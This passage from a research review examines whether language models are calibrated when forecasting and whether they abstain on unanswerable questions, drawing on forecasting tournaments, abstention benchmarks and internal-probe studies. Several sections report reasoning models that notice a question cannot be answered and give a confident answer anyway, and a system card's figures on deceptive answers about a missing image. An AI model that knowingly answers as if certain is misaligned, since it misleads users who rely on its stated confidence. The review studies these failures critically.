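| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | +14.8 | 0.433 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | +16.0 | 0.346 | 0.26 |

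GPT-5.2 was therefore overconfident by about 15 points, not 40. The last column comes from the same published figures. If $A$ is accuracy, $\bar c$ average confidence, $\overline{c^2}$ the average of its square and $c_w$ average confidence when wrong, the Brier score is

$$\overline{c^2} - 2\bigl[\bar c - (1-A)\,c_w\bigr] + A .$$

For GPT-5.2 this is $0.662 - 2(0.801 - 0.347 \times 0.769) + 0.653 = 0.25$. The estimate for Claude, which mostly followed the instruction, is within about 0.01 of the published score, so the other estimates should be roughly right too. A forecaster who gave "yes" a 40% chance every time would have scored 0.24. Nel found that four of the five models did worse than this, most of them far worse, but on the corrected reading all five are close to it.

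Some overconfidence remains after the correction. When the models were more than 90% sure, they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time. Claude's 4.5-point gap could be due to chance, since the margin of error on its accuracy is about 5 points either way, but the other four models' gaps are too large for that. The order of the models still fits Nel's conclusion, because the three models the paper labels as reasoning models are the most overconfident. But they come from three different companies, and the study didn't run any model both with and without extended reasoning.

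### More reasoning in the same model

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) varied the reasoning of a single model. It replayed the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time to models that could search the articles published up to that day. The models forecast 330 events that Al Jazeera reported, such as who would become prime minister of Nepal, and could revise their forecasts daily. They had to think of the possible answers themselves and could give probabilities to up to five.

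GPT 5.5 became more accurate with more reasoning effort, except at the highest setting, which brought no further gain. Its Brier-based score followed a similar trend. The model also searched more at higher effort, so the gain may have come from reading more news. But the Brier-based score penalises confident mistakes, so it should have fallen if reasoning mainly inflated confidence.

GPT 5.5 was the most accurate model, with its top answer right 25% of the time, but it put at least 50% probability on the wrong answer in 27.4% of its misses. GLM 5.1, a weaker model, did so in only 3.7% of its misses. This difference is consistent with more capable models being more overconfident, but a count of confident misses can't establish that alone, because even a calibrated forecaster is wrong on 40% of the answers it gives a 60% chance. GPT 5.5's confident misses made up about 21% of all questions,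 so even if it put at least 50% on every answer it got right, no more than 55% of its forecasts at that level were correct. It was probably overconfident, unless nearly all of those forecasts were close to 50%.

GLM 5.1 was not well calibrated either. Goel and colleagues use a score on which giving no forecast earns 0. If a model names one outcome with probability $p$, and the outcome has a true chance of $q$, its expected score is

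$$q(2p - p^2) - (1-q)p^2 = 2pq - p^2 ,$$

which is negative only when $p$ is more than twice $q$. In the software their developers recommend, GLM 5.1 and the other openly available models scored below zero, while GPT 5.5 scored above it. A model that gives 30% to outcomes that happen 10% of the time never makes a confident miss by the 50% standard, but it claims three times the knowledge it has. By this test the strongest model was the least overconfident.

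The choice of questions makes all the models look worse, because the researchers removed questions that models could already answer confidently from older news. Those questions would have produced many of the models' correct confident forecasts.

### Sport, awards and open conjectures

Language models are fairly well calibrated on sport, which has plenty of past results to learn from. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) treat future events as cases of aleatoric uncertainty. They asked ChatGPT-3.5, Google's Bard and 502 people to predict American football games during the 2023–24 season and then to estimate how many they had got right.

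| | Expected to get right | Got right |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 67.1% | 66.4% |
| Bard | 65.7% | 56.7% |
| People | 58.7% | 60.6% |

ChatGPT's estimate was almost exactly right on average. It hardly changed from week to week (a standard deviation of 2 points), although its results varied a lot (12 points). ChatGPT in effect used a good base rate every week, which is sensible on questions like these. Bard's overconfidence was not quite statistically significant. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024), an earlier account of the project, reports that neither people nor chatbots could tell which of their football picks were more likely to be correct.

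In the same account's Academy Awards test, people significantly overestimated how many winners they would pick, and the chatbots did not. But each chatbot made only ten attempts, compared with 90 human participants. Relative to the spread of its own results, ChatGPT's error was larger than the human one (0.44 standard deviations compared with 0.31), so more attempts might have shown that it was overconfident too.

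The project is better known for finding that chatbots don't lower their confidence after doing badly. Bittel's press article for the university, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, describes this as a general failing. The evidence comes from a game like Pictionary. Gemini, Bard's successor, predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14. This failure of self-assessment concerns a task the model had just finished, and the football and Oscars results don't show it.

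Newer models also do well on sport. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) had seven model versions give the chances of a home win, a draw and an away win in real football matches, and found no consistent overconfidence or underconfidence. However, the study averaged the seven forecasts before checking their calibration, so each model could be more overconfident than the average is. For example, if one model gives a result a 90% chance and another gives it 50%, their average is 70%. The models also rated their confidence, and their favoured result came true in 73% of the matches with the highest ratings and 50% of those with the lowest.

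Models do far worse when they have no record to consult. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a leading model chose open conjectures in geometry and estimated its chance of resolving each one. Its estimates averaged 61.7% across 87 problems, which implies about 54 successes, but it resolved only nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, compared with 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time and 0.09 for forecasting 10%. The model still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.71. Letting it choose its own problems probably widened the gap between its estimates and its results, because it would tend to pick problems whose chances it overestimated.

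This fits the results for lifespans, where capable reasoning models stated the odds accurately, and software repairs, where they did not. Football forecasts can draw on league tables and betting odds, but nobody has published a success rate for a new model on a new set of conjectures. The end of a boom falls between the two, since past booms offer a few rough precedents.

### Changing a forecast when news arrives

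A forecaster can start with sensible odds and become overconfident by failing to revise them. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, took 1,613 pairs of questions and news items from Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events. They asked each model for a forecast before and after it saw the news, and compared the change with the change in the website's average forecast. Comparing models with the crowd instead of the outcome avoids penalising them for reasonable doubt about something that later happened.

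The models changed their forecasts too little in response to news. Reasoning models did better than their ordinary counterparts, but even the best matched the direction of the crowd's movement (up, down or unchanged) only 35% of the time. When the researchers asked directly whether the news should raise or lower the forecast, the best figure rose to 49%, so the models understood the news better than their forecasts suggested. All the models' forecasts were further from the crowd's after they read the news. Giving them the full sequence of earlier news items didn't help, and made the two larger reasoning models worse.

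The method explains part of this result. The models gave their forecasts on a scale from 1 to 10, which could not register a correct move from 60% to 62%, but any movement by the crowd counted, however small. A second measure, which used internal probabilities and ignored small changes, gave similar results, so the scale is probably not the whole explanation. The models were also small (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) and much weaker than the leading models of the time.

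Goel and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in leading models. They gave five models the same poor initial forecasts, made by the weakest of the five. Although the models saw their negative scores as questions resolved and had three months of news, none recovered even to the score for making no forecast. GPT 5.5 also did better when it approached each question fresh the day before it resolved (31% right) than when it had been revising its own earlier forecasts (25%). Models sometimes treated their earlier notes as established fact, which made them overconfident. Similarly, a chatbot asked again about the housing market in the same long conversation may rely too heavily on what it said the first time.

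### Level with the best human forecasters

Large tournaments provide the strongest evidence that forecasts have improved. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions. When superforecasters still led, by 0.017 Brier points, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimated that the gap equaled about a year of AI progress and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

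The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the top AI systems, which were the leading entry from Cassi AI and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The p-values ranged from 0.14 to 0.41, which doesn't prove that there is no difference. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets.

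Metaculus runs a separate contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where 0 is a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
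| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), although they took the top four places in the individual ranking. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He reversed that judgment in August 2026 in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), noting that bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition.

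These results limit how overconfident the leading systems can be. If a forecaster's confidence is 15 points too high on average, as GPT-5.2's was on KalshiBench, miscalibration adds at least $0.15^2 = 0.0225$ to its Brier score. That is more than the gap that used to separate the best models from superforecasters. A system could offset this penalty only by being considerably better than superforecasters at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't.

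But the tournament entries are systems built around models. Cassi's system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models. A tournament can therefore show that someone got good probabilities from language models, but a person who types the same question into a chatbot may get a less careful forecast. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, far behind the professionals.

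### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts date from a single session in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions in teams, which earlier trials found to be more accurate. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute statistically adjusts for question difficulty to compare them with the superforecasters.

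The institute acknowledges most of these problems. It warns that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time, that rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping margins of error are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus contest uses current human forecasts instead of an old baseline, and its result was also close to a tie.

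The other main objection is that ForecastBench shows entrants a market price for each market question, recorded ten days before the forecasts are due. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used 423,396 resolved forecasts to calculate how much the prices help. The scores below are on ForecastBench's index, where 100 is perfect.

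| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | about 50 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Without the market price, ForecastBench's own runs were barely more accurate than a constant forecast of 50%. Those runs lack the search tools that tournament entrants use, so they understate what a good system can do without the price. With the price, the runs were still less accurate than the price itself. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the due date, and none was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The due-date price was slightly more accurate than the older price provided to the entries. The superforecasters also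 saw the prices, so the comparison was fair in that respect.

The market price matters more for calibration, however, than for the contest. A price near 50% is a sign that informed people consider the question very uncertain, and a model that repeats it will look well calibrated on questions where it might otherwise have been overconfident. Consistent with this, Dominus found that entrants did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, which is where badly overconfident forecasters would have done worst. That is reassuring about systems that can look up a price, but it is little evidence of how a model would judge the uncertainty by itself, and many questions people ask chatbots have no market.

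Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low nineties and the AI below 90%. The cut came, and the company counts the superforecasters' higher forecast as better judgment. But one meeting can't show which probability was right. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by 0.0064 when the event happens and worsens it by 0.15 when it doesn't, so it improves the expected score only if the event is nearly certain. One superforecaster, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, thought the last part of the gap would be hard for AI to close because it required "knowing when not to be confident".

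### Why pooled scores hide the unforecastable questions

Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. A forecaster does well on these by recognising that they are nearly settled. The market's average Brier score over all the market questions is about 0.08, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%, so the typical question can be forecast much better than chance.

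A good average over such a set can hide serious overconfidence on the few questions that nobody can answer. Suppose that one question in ten is a pure coin toss. A calibrated forecaster says 50% on those and scores 0.25, and averages 0.05 on the rest. A more knowledgeable but overconfident one says 80% on the coin tosses, for an expected score of $0.5 \times 0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.64 = 0.34$, and averages 0.04 on the rest. Their overall scores are

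$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.070 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9 \times 0.04 + 0.1 \times 0.34 = 0.070 .$$

A forecaster with no overconfidence would tie on the leaderboard with one who overstates every coin toss by 30 points, and would lose if the second knew slightly more. Progress on ForecastBench is therefore compatible with both the optimistic view and its rivals. Most of it could come from better information about questions whose answers can be found, such as whether a bill with enough votes will pass.

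A model can separate events that happen from events that don't and still be overconfident. For example, a model that gave 95% to events with a 70% chance and 5% to events with a 30% chance would separate them well, but it would be overconfident by 25 points on every one. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports good separation for all its models, which include two generations each from OpenAI and Google, but this doesn't show whether the newer models are more or less overconfident. That comparison requires calibration curves for both generations on the same questions, sorted by how predictable the questions were.

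Share prices would be a good test of overconfidence on unforecastable questions. Whether a share will be higher in a month is close to a coin toss for anyone with only public information, because traders have already acted on what they know. A calibrated model should stay near 50%, perhaps a little above, since shares tend to rise over time. Any systematic departure from this would be overconfidence, and measuring it wouldn't require an estimate of how much a better-informed forecaster would have known. A hundred independent questions would be enough to detect an excess of 10 percentage points, but shares rise and fall together, so a hundred forecasts for the same month would provide much less evidence.

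ForecastBench includes questions built from Yahoo! Finance data, but it pools them with questions about armed conflict, economic statistics and Wikipedia in a single score. The nearest separate result comes from 11 KalshiBench questions about cryptocurrencies. Claude Opus 4.5 got seven of them wrong, yet its Brier score was 0.240, slightly better than the 0.25 it would have earned by always answering 50%. That score means the average probability it gave to the wrong outcome in those seven cases was at most 61%. The model had little idea what would happen, and it gave probabilities that reflected this. Eleven questions provide only very weak evidence, but it favours the optimistic view, at least for the best-calibrated model in that test.

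All of these are yes-or-no questions. Merrill and colleagues found that capable models did better in this format even when the same forecasts did worse by CRPS. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions, which ask for a range of values instead of a single probability, to ForecastBench in autumn 2026. Researchers could then check how often real outcomes fall within the models' ranges, and whether capable models set the upper end too high when a quantity is growing fast. Share prices would again be a useful check, because a share's past swings suggest how wide a one-month range should be. A much narrower range would be justified only if the model had information that investors lack.

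## Whether better models say "unknown" more often

A forecasting test requires a number, but a chatbot can also reply that nobody knows, which is often the most honest answer to a question like which year the next crash will come. If calibration improves with capability, better models should give this reply more often when it is warranted. If training pushes models to commit to answers, better models should give it less often, and reasoning models least often. The view about trends does not imply either result.

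### Collections of unanswerable questions

Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, paid online workers to write 3,437 questions with no definite answer, a collection called Known-Unknown Questions. About a third concern either the future or unsolved problems: 659 are about the future, such as "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?", and 437 are about unsolved problems. The rest are matters of opinion, counterfactual, based on a false assumption or too vague to answer. The researchers added a similar number of ordinary trivia questions that resembled the unanswerable ones.

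The models saw each question without any hint that it might have no answer, and software checked their replies for phrases like "It is difficult to predict". A model can do badly here by answering the unanswerable or by hedging about everything, and the F1 score takes both into account. Let recall $R$ be the share of unanswerable questions on which the model expresses uncertainty, and precision $P$ the share of its uncertain replies that concern unanswerable questions. Then

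$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Half the questions are unanswerable, so a model that hedged every time would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2, post-trained | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 and GPT-4 scored 0.76. Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that bigger models tend to do better, but the smallest Llama model scored higher than the larger ones both before and after post-training. Post-training improved scores at every size, which counts against the view that it makes models commit to answers. GPT-4 did only modestly better than a model that hedged about everything. These scores pool all the categories, so they don't show how the models did on questions about the future.

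Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) built a similar collection, SelfAware, described in a paper with the same title as Nel's. They gathered questions from websites such as Quora and kept 1,032 that three reviewers independently judged unanswerable. Of the 100 they sorted by hand, 15 were about the future, such as "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?", and 25 were about matters on which scientists disagree. The rest were philosophical, a matter of taste or mathematically unsolvable. SelfAware also has 2,337 answerable questions.

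In the GPT-3 and InstructGPT families, F1 rose with model size. Post-training also helped. Vicuna, a post-trained model with 13 billion parameters, beat the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model. GPT-4 scored 75% on a sample of 100 questions, and two human volunteers averaged 85%. These results fit the optimistic view better than the Llama 2 results do, but the scoring is flawed because it counts any uncertainty about an answerable question as a mistake. GPT-4 gave the right answer to only 43% of the answerable questions, and admitting that it didn't know the others would have lowered its F1.

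*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that a model can identify the unanswerable questions in the SelfAware dataset by reading comprehension alone, without any awareness of what it knows. This objection matters less for unforecastable questions, because they are unforecastable regardless of the model's knowledge. But a model could do well on them just by hedging whenever a question mentions a future date, and it would then also hedge about the date of Easter in 2050, which can be calculated.

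### AbstentionBench

The largest test of this kind is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta. It gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The questions that call for abstention fall into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, answers that have changed since the model's training, answers that depend on opinion, missing information, and unclear requests. The researchers created three of the datasets by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems. One of the resulting questions was "How many bolts in total does it take?" A reasoning model treated this as a question about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000.

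A second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention, broadly defined to include saying "I don't know", asking for clarification, correcting a false premise, or answering with enough caveats. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 88% of a sample of replies. Its prompt also included whether the answer key called for abstention, which may have influenced borderline decisions. The main measure was recall, because precision was close to 1 for most models on most datasets: they rarely abstained when they should have answered.

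Model size made almost no difference among Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The post-trained versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained on 66%, 64% and 68% of the questions they should have declined to answer. Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion parameters, had the best average at 71%, just ahead of GPT-4o at 69%. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that scaling models up does little to improve abstention.

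Their own results include an exception. The Allen Institute for AI has published its Tülu 3 models at each stage of post-training, starting from the Llama 3.1 base models. The table gives average recall across all datasets.

| | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 44% | 49% |
| Tülu 3, after example answers | 43% | 57% |
| Tülu 3, after training on preferences | 53% | 67% |
| Tülu 3, after training on checked answers | 51% | 66% |
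| Llama 3.1, Meta's own post-training | 66% | 64% |

The larger Tülu model scored about 14 points higher than the smaller one at every stage of post-training. Tülu's training data included examples from one of the benchmark's sources, and the larger model may have learned more from them. Size can therefore help a model learn to abstain, but Meta's post-training brought its 8-billion-parameter model to the same level without the extra size.

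The table also shows that recall rose by ten points at both sizes during preference training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this training teaches models to sound certain. The broad definition of abstention may partly explain the rise, since raters may like thorough answers, which have more room for caveats. Training on checked answers lowered recall, as one would expect if it rewards guessing, but only by a point or two.

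The fall was much larger in models that other developers had trained specifically to reason. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary post-trained models they came from. Abstention recall fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B to 46% for its DeepSeek R1 version, and from 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B to 43% for s1.1. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by 3 and 5 points. They report the average loss of abstention as 24%, but this is 24 percentage points, or about 35% of the original recall.

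Two pairs are a small sample, and one detail of the method may have exaggerated the difference. The researchers ended the reasoning by inserting the words "Final Answer", a cue for a definite reply that the ordinary models did not receive. OpenAI's o1 also reasons at length, yet its recall was 66%, the same as Llama 3.1 8B's. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy and either lowered its recall or left it unchanged, depending on the dataset. o1's recall showed no clear trend as reasoning effort increased. On science questions with the background removed, it was 63% at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

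### Unknown answers, missing information and false premises

These averages are weak evidence about unforecastable questions. Only five of the benchmark's 30 question sets belong to the group with unknown answers, so the 24-point fall mainly reflects the other groups. One of the five doesn't really fit, because it contains requests that a text-only model can't carry out, such as translating an audio file.

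Kirichenko and colleagues report that the models generally had difficulty abstaining, except on questions whose answers are unknown. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 79% of these, compared with 69% of questions with missing information and 53% of those with a false premise. The unknown-answer group includes the Known-Unknown Questions about the future. When asked which country would host the 2050 Olympics, Qwen 2.5 replied that nobody had chosen one yet.

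In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran parts of the benchmark on newer models, using one dataset for each group. The table gives recall for four of these models.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| False premise | 56% | 59% | 67% |
| Missing information | 62% | 68% | 62% |
| Answer has changed since training | 73% | 36% | 20% |

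All three models abstained much more reliably when nobody knew the answer than when the question had a false premise or lacked information. Their ranking also depended on the type of question, which a single abstention score would hide. Gemini 3 was the best at detecting false premises and the worst at abstaining when the answer was unknown.

The top row rests on only 23 unanswerable questions, from BIG-Bench's Known Unknowns set. Gemini 3 missed four of them and GPT-5.2 missed one. When BIG-Bench came out in 2022, the set was multiple-choice, and Yin and colleagues report that models did barely better than chance on it. By 2025, most of the models Kirichenko and colleagues tested were close to perfect. This progress on questions that nobody can answer favours the optimistic view, although the questions have been public for years and may be in the models' training data.

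The set is now too easy to separate strong models from weak ones. Pan and colleagues also tested several versions of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained to abstain, and every version identified at least 22 of the 23 unanswerable questions. The questions are also obviously unanswerable, unlike many real requests for forecasts. "Should I sell my house this year or next?" depends on a forecast of house prices, but its wording doesn't indicate that prices are hard to predict.

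### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

When a reasoning model fails to abstain, most of the evidence suggests that it noticed the question was unanswerable and answered anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge found many more expressions of uncertainty when it read the reasoning as well as the final answer. In one case, the researchers had deleted a ladder's length from a problem about how fast it was sliding down a wall. The model s1.1 wrote repeatedly that the length was missing, tried several possible lengths, and then picked one of the listed answers.

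Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied the same failure in mathematics problems that lack a necessary condition. They found that reasoning models can recognise the flaws in these problems but still don't abstain, which they describe as a mismatch between what a model has worked out internally and how it answers. Their remedy monitors the model for signs that it has recognised the flaw, then intervenes while it is answering. This significantly raised the abstention rate without hurting performance on ordinary problems, which would be hard to explain if the models had not recognised the flaws.

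Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison so far in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They tested six open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, each available in a reasoning version and an ordinary "instruct" version. Each model received 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, which includes school mathematics problems with one number removed. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to abstain if so.

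Despite the warning, every reasoning model was worse at abstaining than at answering. The instruct models were better at abstaining than at answering, a result that came from four of the six pairs. The researchers attribute the difference to reasoning training. The reasoning models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning anyway. They wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones.

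Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave 24 of the questions to people and analysed the answers of 83 participants. The participants recognised unanswerable questions well above chance, took about as long on them as on answerable ones, and did better than all the reasoning models. However, they only had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", so they always saw the option to abstain, whereas the models had to write their own replies.

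These studies mostly concern missing information, and the explanation carries over only partly to forecasts. A model can notice that a problem omits the length of a ladder, but someone asking when a boom will end has left out nothing they could have supplied. How the model then deals with the unknown may matter more. Tsvilodub and colleagues observed that reasoning models often fill a gap with a typical value, such as a common number of students on a campus. This is a mistake in a mathematics problem, where the one right answer depends on the true number, but it's a reasonable way to start a forecast, because a typical value is a base rate. That may be why reasoning models could do so well on LifeEval, which required them to say how likely their guess was to be right, while doing badly on AbstentionBench, which did not.

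### Why an abstention rate doesn't measure calibration

A model that abstains more often can be worse calibrated. Suppose a model refuses to call 90 out of 100 fair coin tosses and is 95% sure of its call on each of the other ten. On the tosses it does call, it is overconfident by 45 points on average. A model that gives heads a 50% chance every time never abstains and isn't overconfident. A model that refuses every forecast avoids overconfidence too, but it is useless.

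The broad definition in AbstentionBench avoids part of this problem but creates another. A useful reply that gives the odds and adds that nobody can be sure would probably count as an abstention, which is fair. A flat refusal would probably count too, although it isn't useful. So might a reply that names 2028 after saying that booms are hard to predict, even though it could easily leave the user with a date in mind. Each reply counted as an abstention would raise a model's recall by the same amount.

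*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses SelfAware among other tests, but on SelfAware it reports only how often a model declines the unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would score 100%. A higher SelfAware score could therefore mean better judgment or simply more refusals.

A low abstention rate is more informative than a high one. Naming the best-performing share of the next decade without any caveat is overconfident even if the model gives no probability, because nobody knows the answer. A refusal to answer doesn't show whether the model would have given sensible odds when pressed.

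### Newer models

Since 2025, developers have begun to train models against these failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, with its predecessor, o3. OpenAI had rewarded the new model for admitting that it couldn't complete impossible tasks, including requests with an essential part missing. The rate of deceptive answers to questions about an image that the researchers had removed fell from 87% to 9%, but recall on AbstentionBench rose only from 44% to 53%. The training evidently worked best on cases that resembled the training tasks. Even 53% is below the 66% that Kirichenko and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B, although the two groups may have run the benchmark differently.

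The same document has results for SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues also used. The share of questions with no answer is 100% minus the shares answered correctly and incorrectly.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of those not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| GPT-5 Main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 87% |
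| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| GPT-5 Thinking nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 35% |

The last column shows how often a model gave a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one. OpenAI's newer flagship did this slightly less often than its older one. Within the GPT-5 generation, however, GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Main (the faster model that handles most questions) knew far more than the mini and nano versions but also guessed much more often when they didn't know the answer. A model that knows more has some reason to trust its guesses, but when GPT-5 Thinking lacked the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one.

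The company Artificial Analysis uses that last column as its "hallucination rate" in a benchmark of facts from fields such as law, health and business. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed it to penalise wrong guesses, unlike tests that count only right answers. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining costs nothing. If $a$ is accuracy and $h$ the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers is $h(1-a)$, and so

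$$\text{net score} = a - h(1-a).$$

Any two of these figures determine the third. The table applies the formula to figures from the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and to figures the software company CodingFleet compiled in May 2026 for two older models.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (May) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
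| Gemini 3.1 Pro (May) | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the October list, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. Claude gave a wrong answer to about two thirds of the questions it didn't get right, compared with about one in nine for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model. Models near the top of the field can therefore differ widely in how often they guess instead of abstaining, which supports the argument of Kalai and colleagues that this depends on what developers reward. Google's models also seem to have changed quickly. The share of wrong answers fell from 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, even though the October version of the test had dropped some of the easier questions.

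A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself indicate a good model. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's list, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can get a rate that low only by declining or partly answering nearly every question it can't get right. A model that can get very few questions right can do this by declining almost everything.

Progress has been less steady for agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether they hold back when they shouldn't act. GPT-4o averaged 33%, GPT-5 50%, GPT-5.1 41% and GPT-5.5 53%. On the paper's other average, GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-5.5, by 66.5% to 59.8%. GPT-5.5 was among the better models in its family at holding back from tasks but very poor at holding back from factual guesses, which suggests that a model's willingness to abstain in one setting is a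 weak guide to its willingness in another.

The pattern that Kirichenko and colleagues found in 2025 therefore only partly holds. Open reasoning models still abstain less than their instruct versions when information is missing, and more capable models still aren't reliably more willing to say they don't know. But reasoning no longer makes frontier models abstain less as a general rule, and Google's latest models decline most of the questions they can't answer. Models of all sizes were already doing well in 2025 on questions that nobody can answer, at least when the wording made this obvious. None of the newer tests focuses on the future, so a model that declines to guess an obscure date in legal history may still name the year in which house prices will fall.

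## Whether models can tell the unpredictable from the unknown, and learn to say so

When a chatbot confidently names the year in which a boom will end, its network may contain no signal that the year is unpredictable, or it may contain one that training never rewarded the model for reporting. If the signal exists, developers could get existing models to report it by changing how they reward them. Without one, the same change would at best produce a model that hedges whenever a question mentions the future.

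### Looking for chance inside the network

The words "Vänern is the largest lake in" have essentially one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. A small language model may be equally unsure of the next word in both cases, but learning more geography would remove its uncertainty only in the first. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's network represents this difference.

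Nobody knows the true probabilities of the next word in ordinary text, so the researchers used a larger model as a stand-in. They picked places in new Wikipedia articles where LLaMA 7B was about as unsure as if it were choosing among four to eight equally likely words. They labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if a larger LLaMA model was almost certain of the next word, and "aleatoric-like" if the larger model was just as unsure. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the small model's internal activity alone. The table gives the probe's AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5.

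| Text | Labels from LLaMA 30B | Labels from LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Computer code | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 |

A classifier that used only the amount of the small model's uncertainty scored 0.54 on Wikipedia. The network's activity therefore carries information about the kind of uncertainty as well as the amount. The probe was trained only on Wikipedia but also worked on code and speeches, so it probably had not just learned which words tend to come before names and dates. But the test was easier than real use because the researchers left out cases that fell between the two labels. When they included those cases, accuracy dropped from the high 80s to about 75%.

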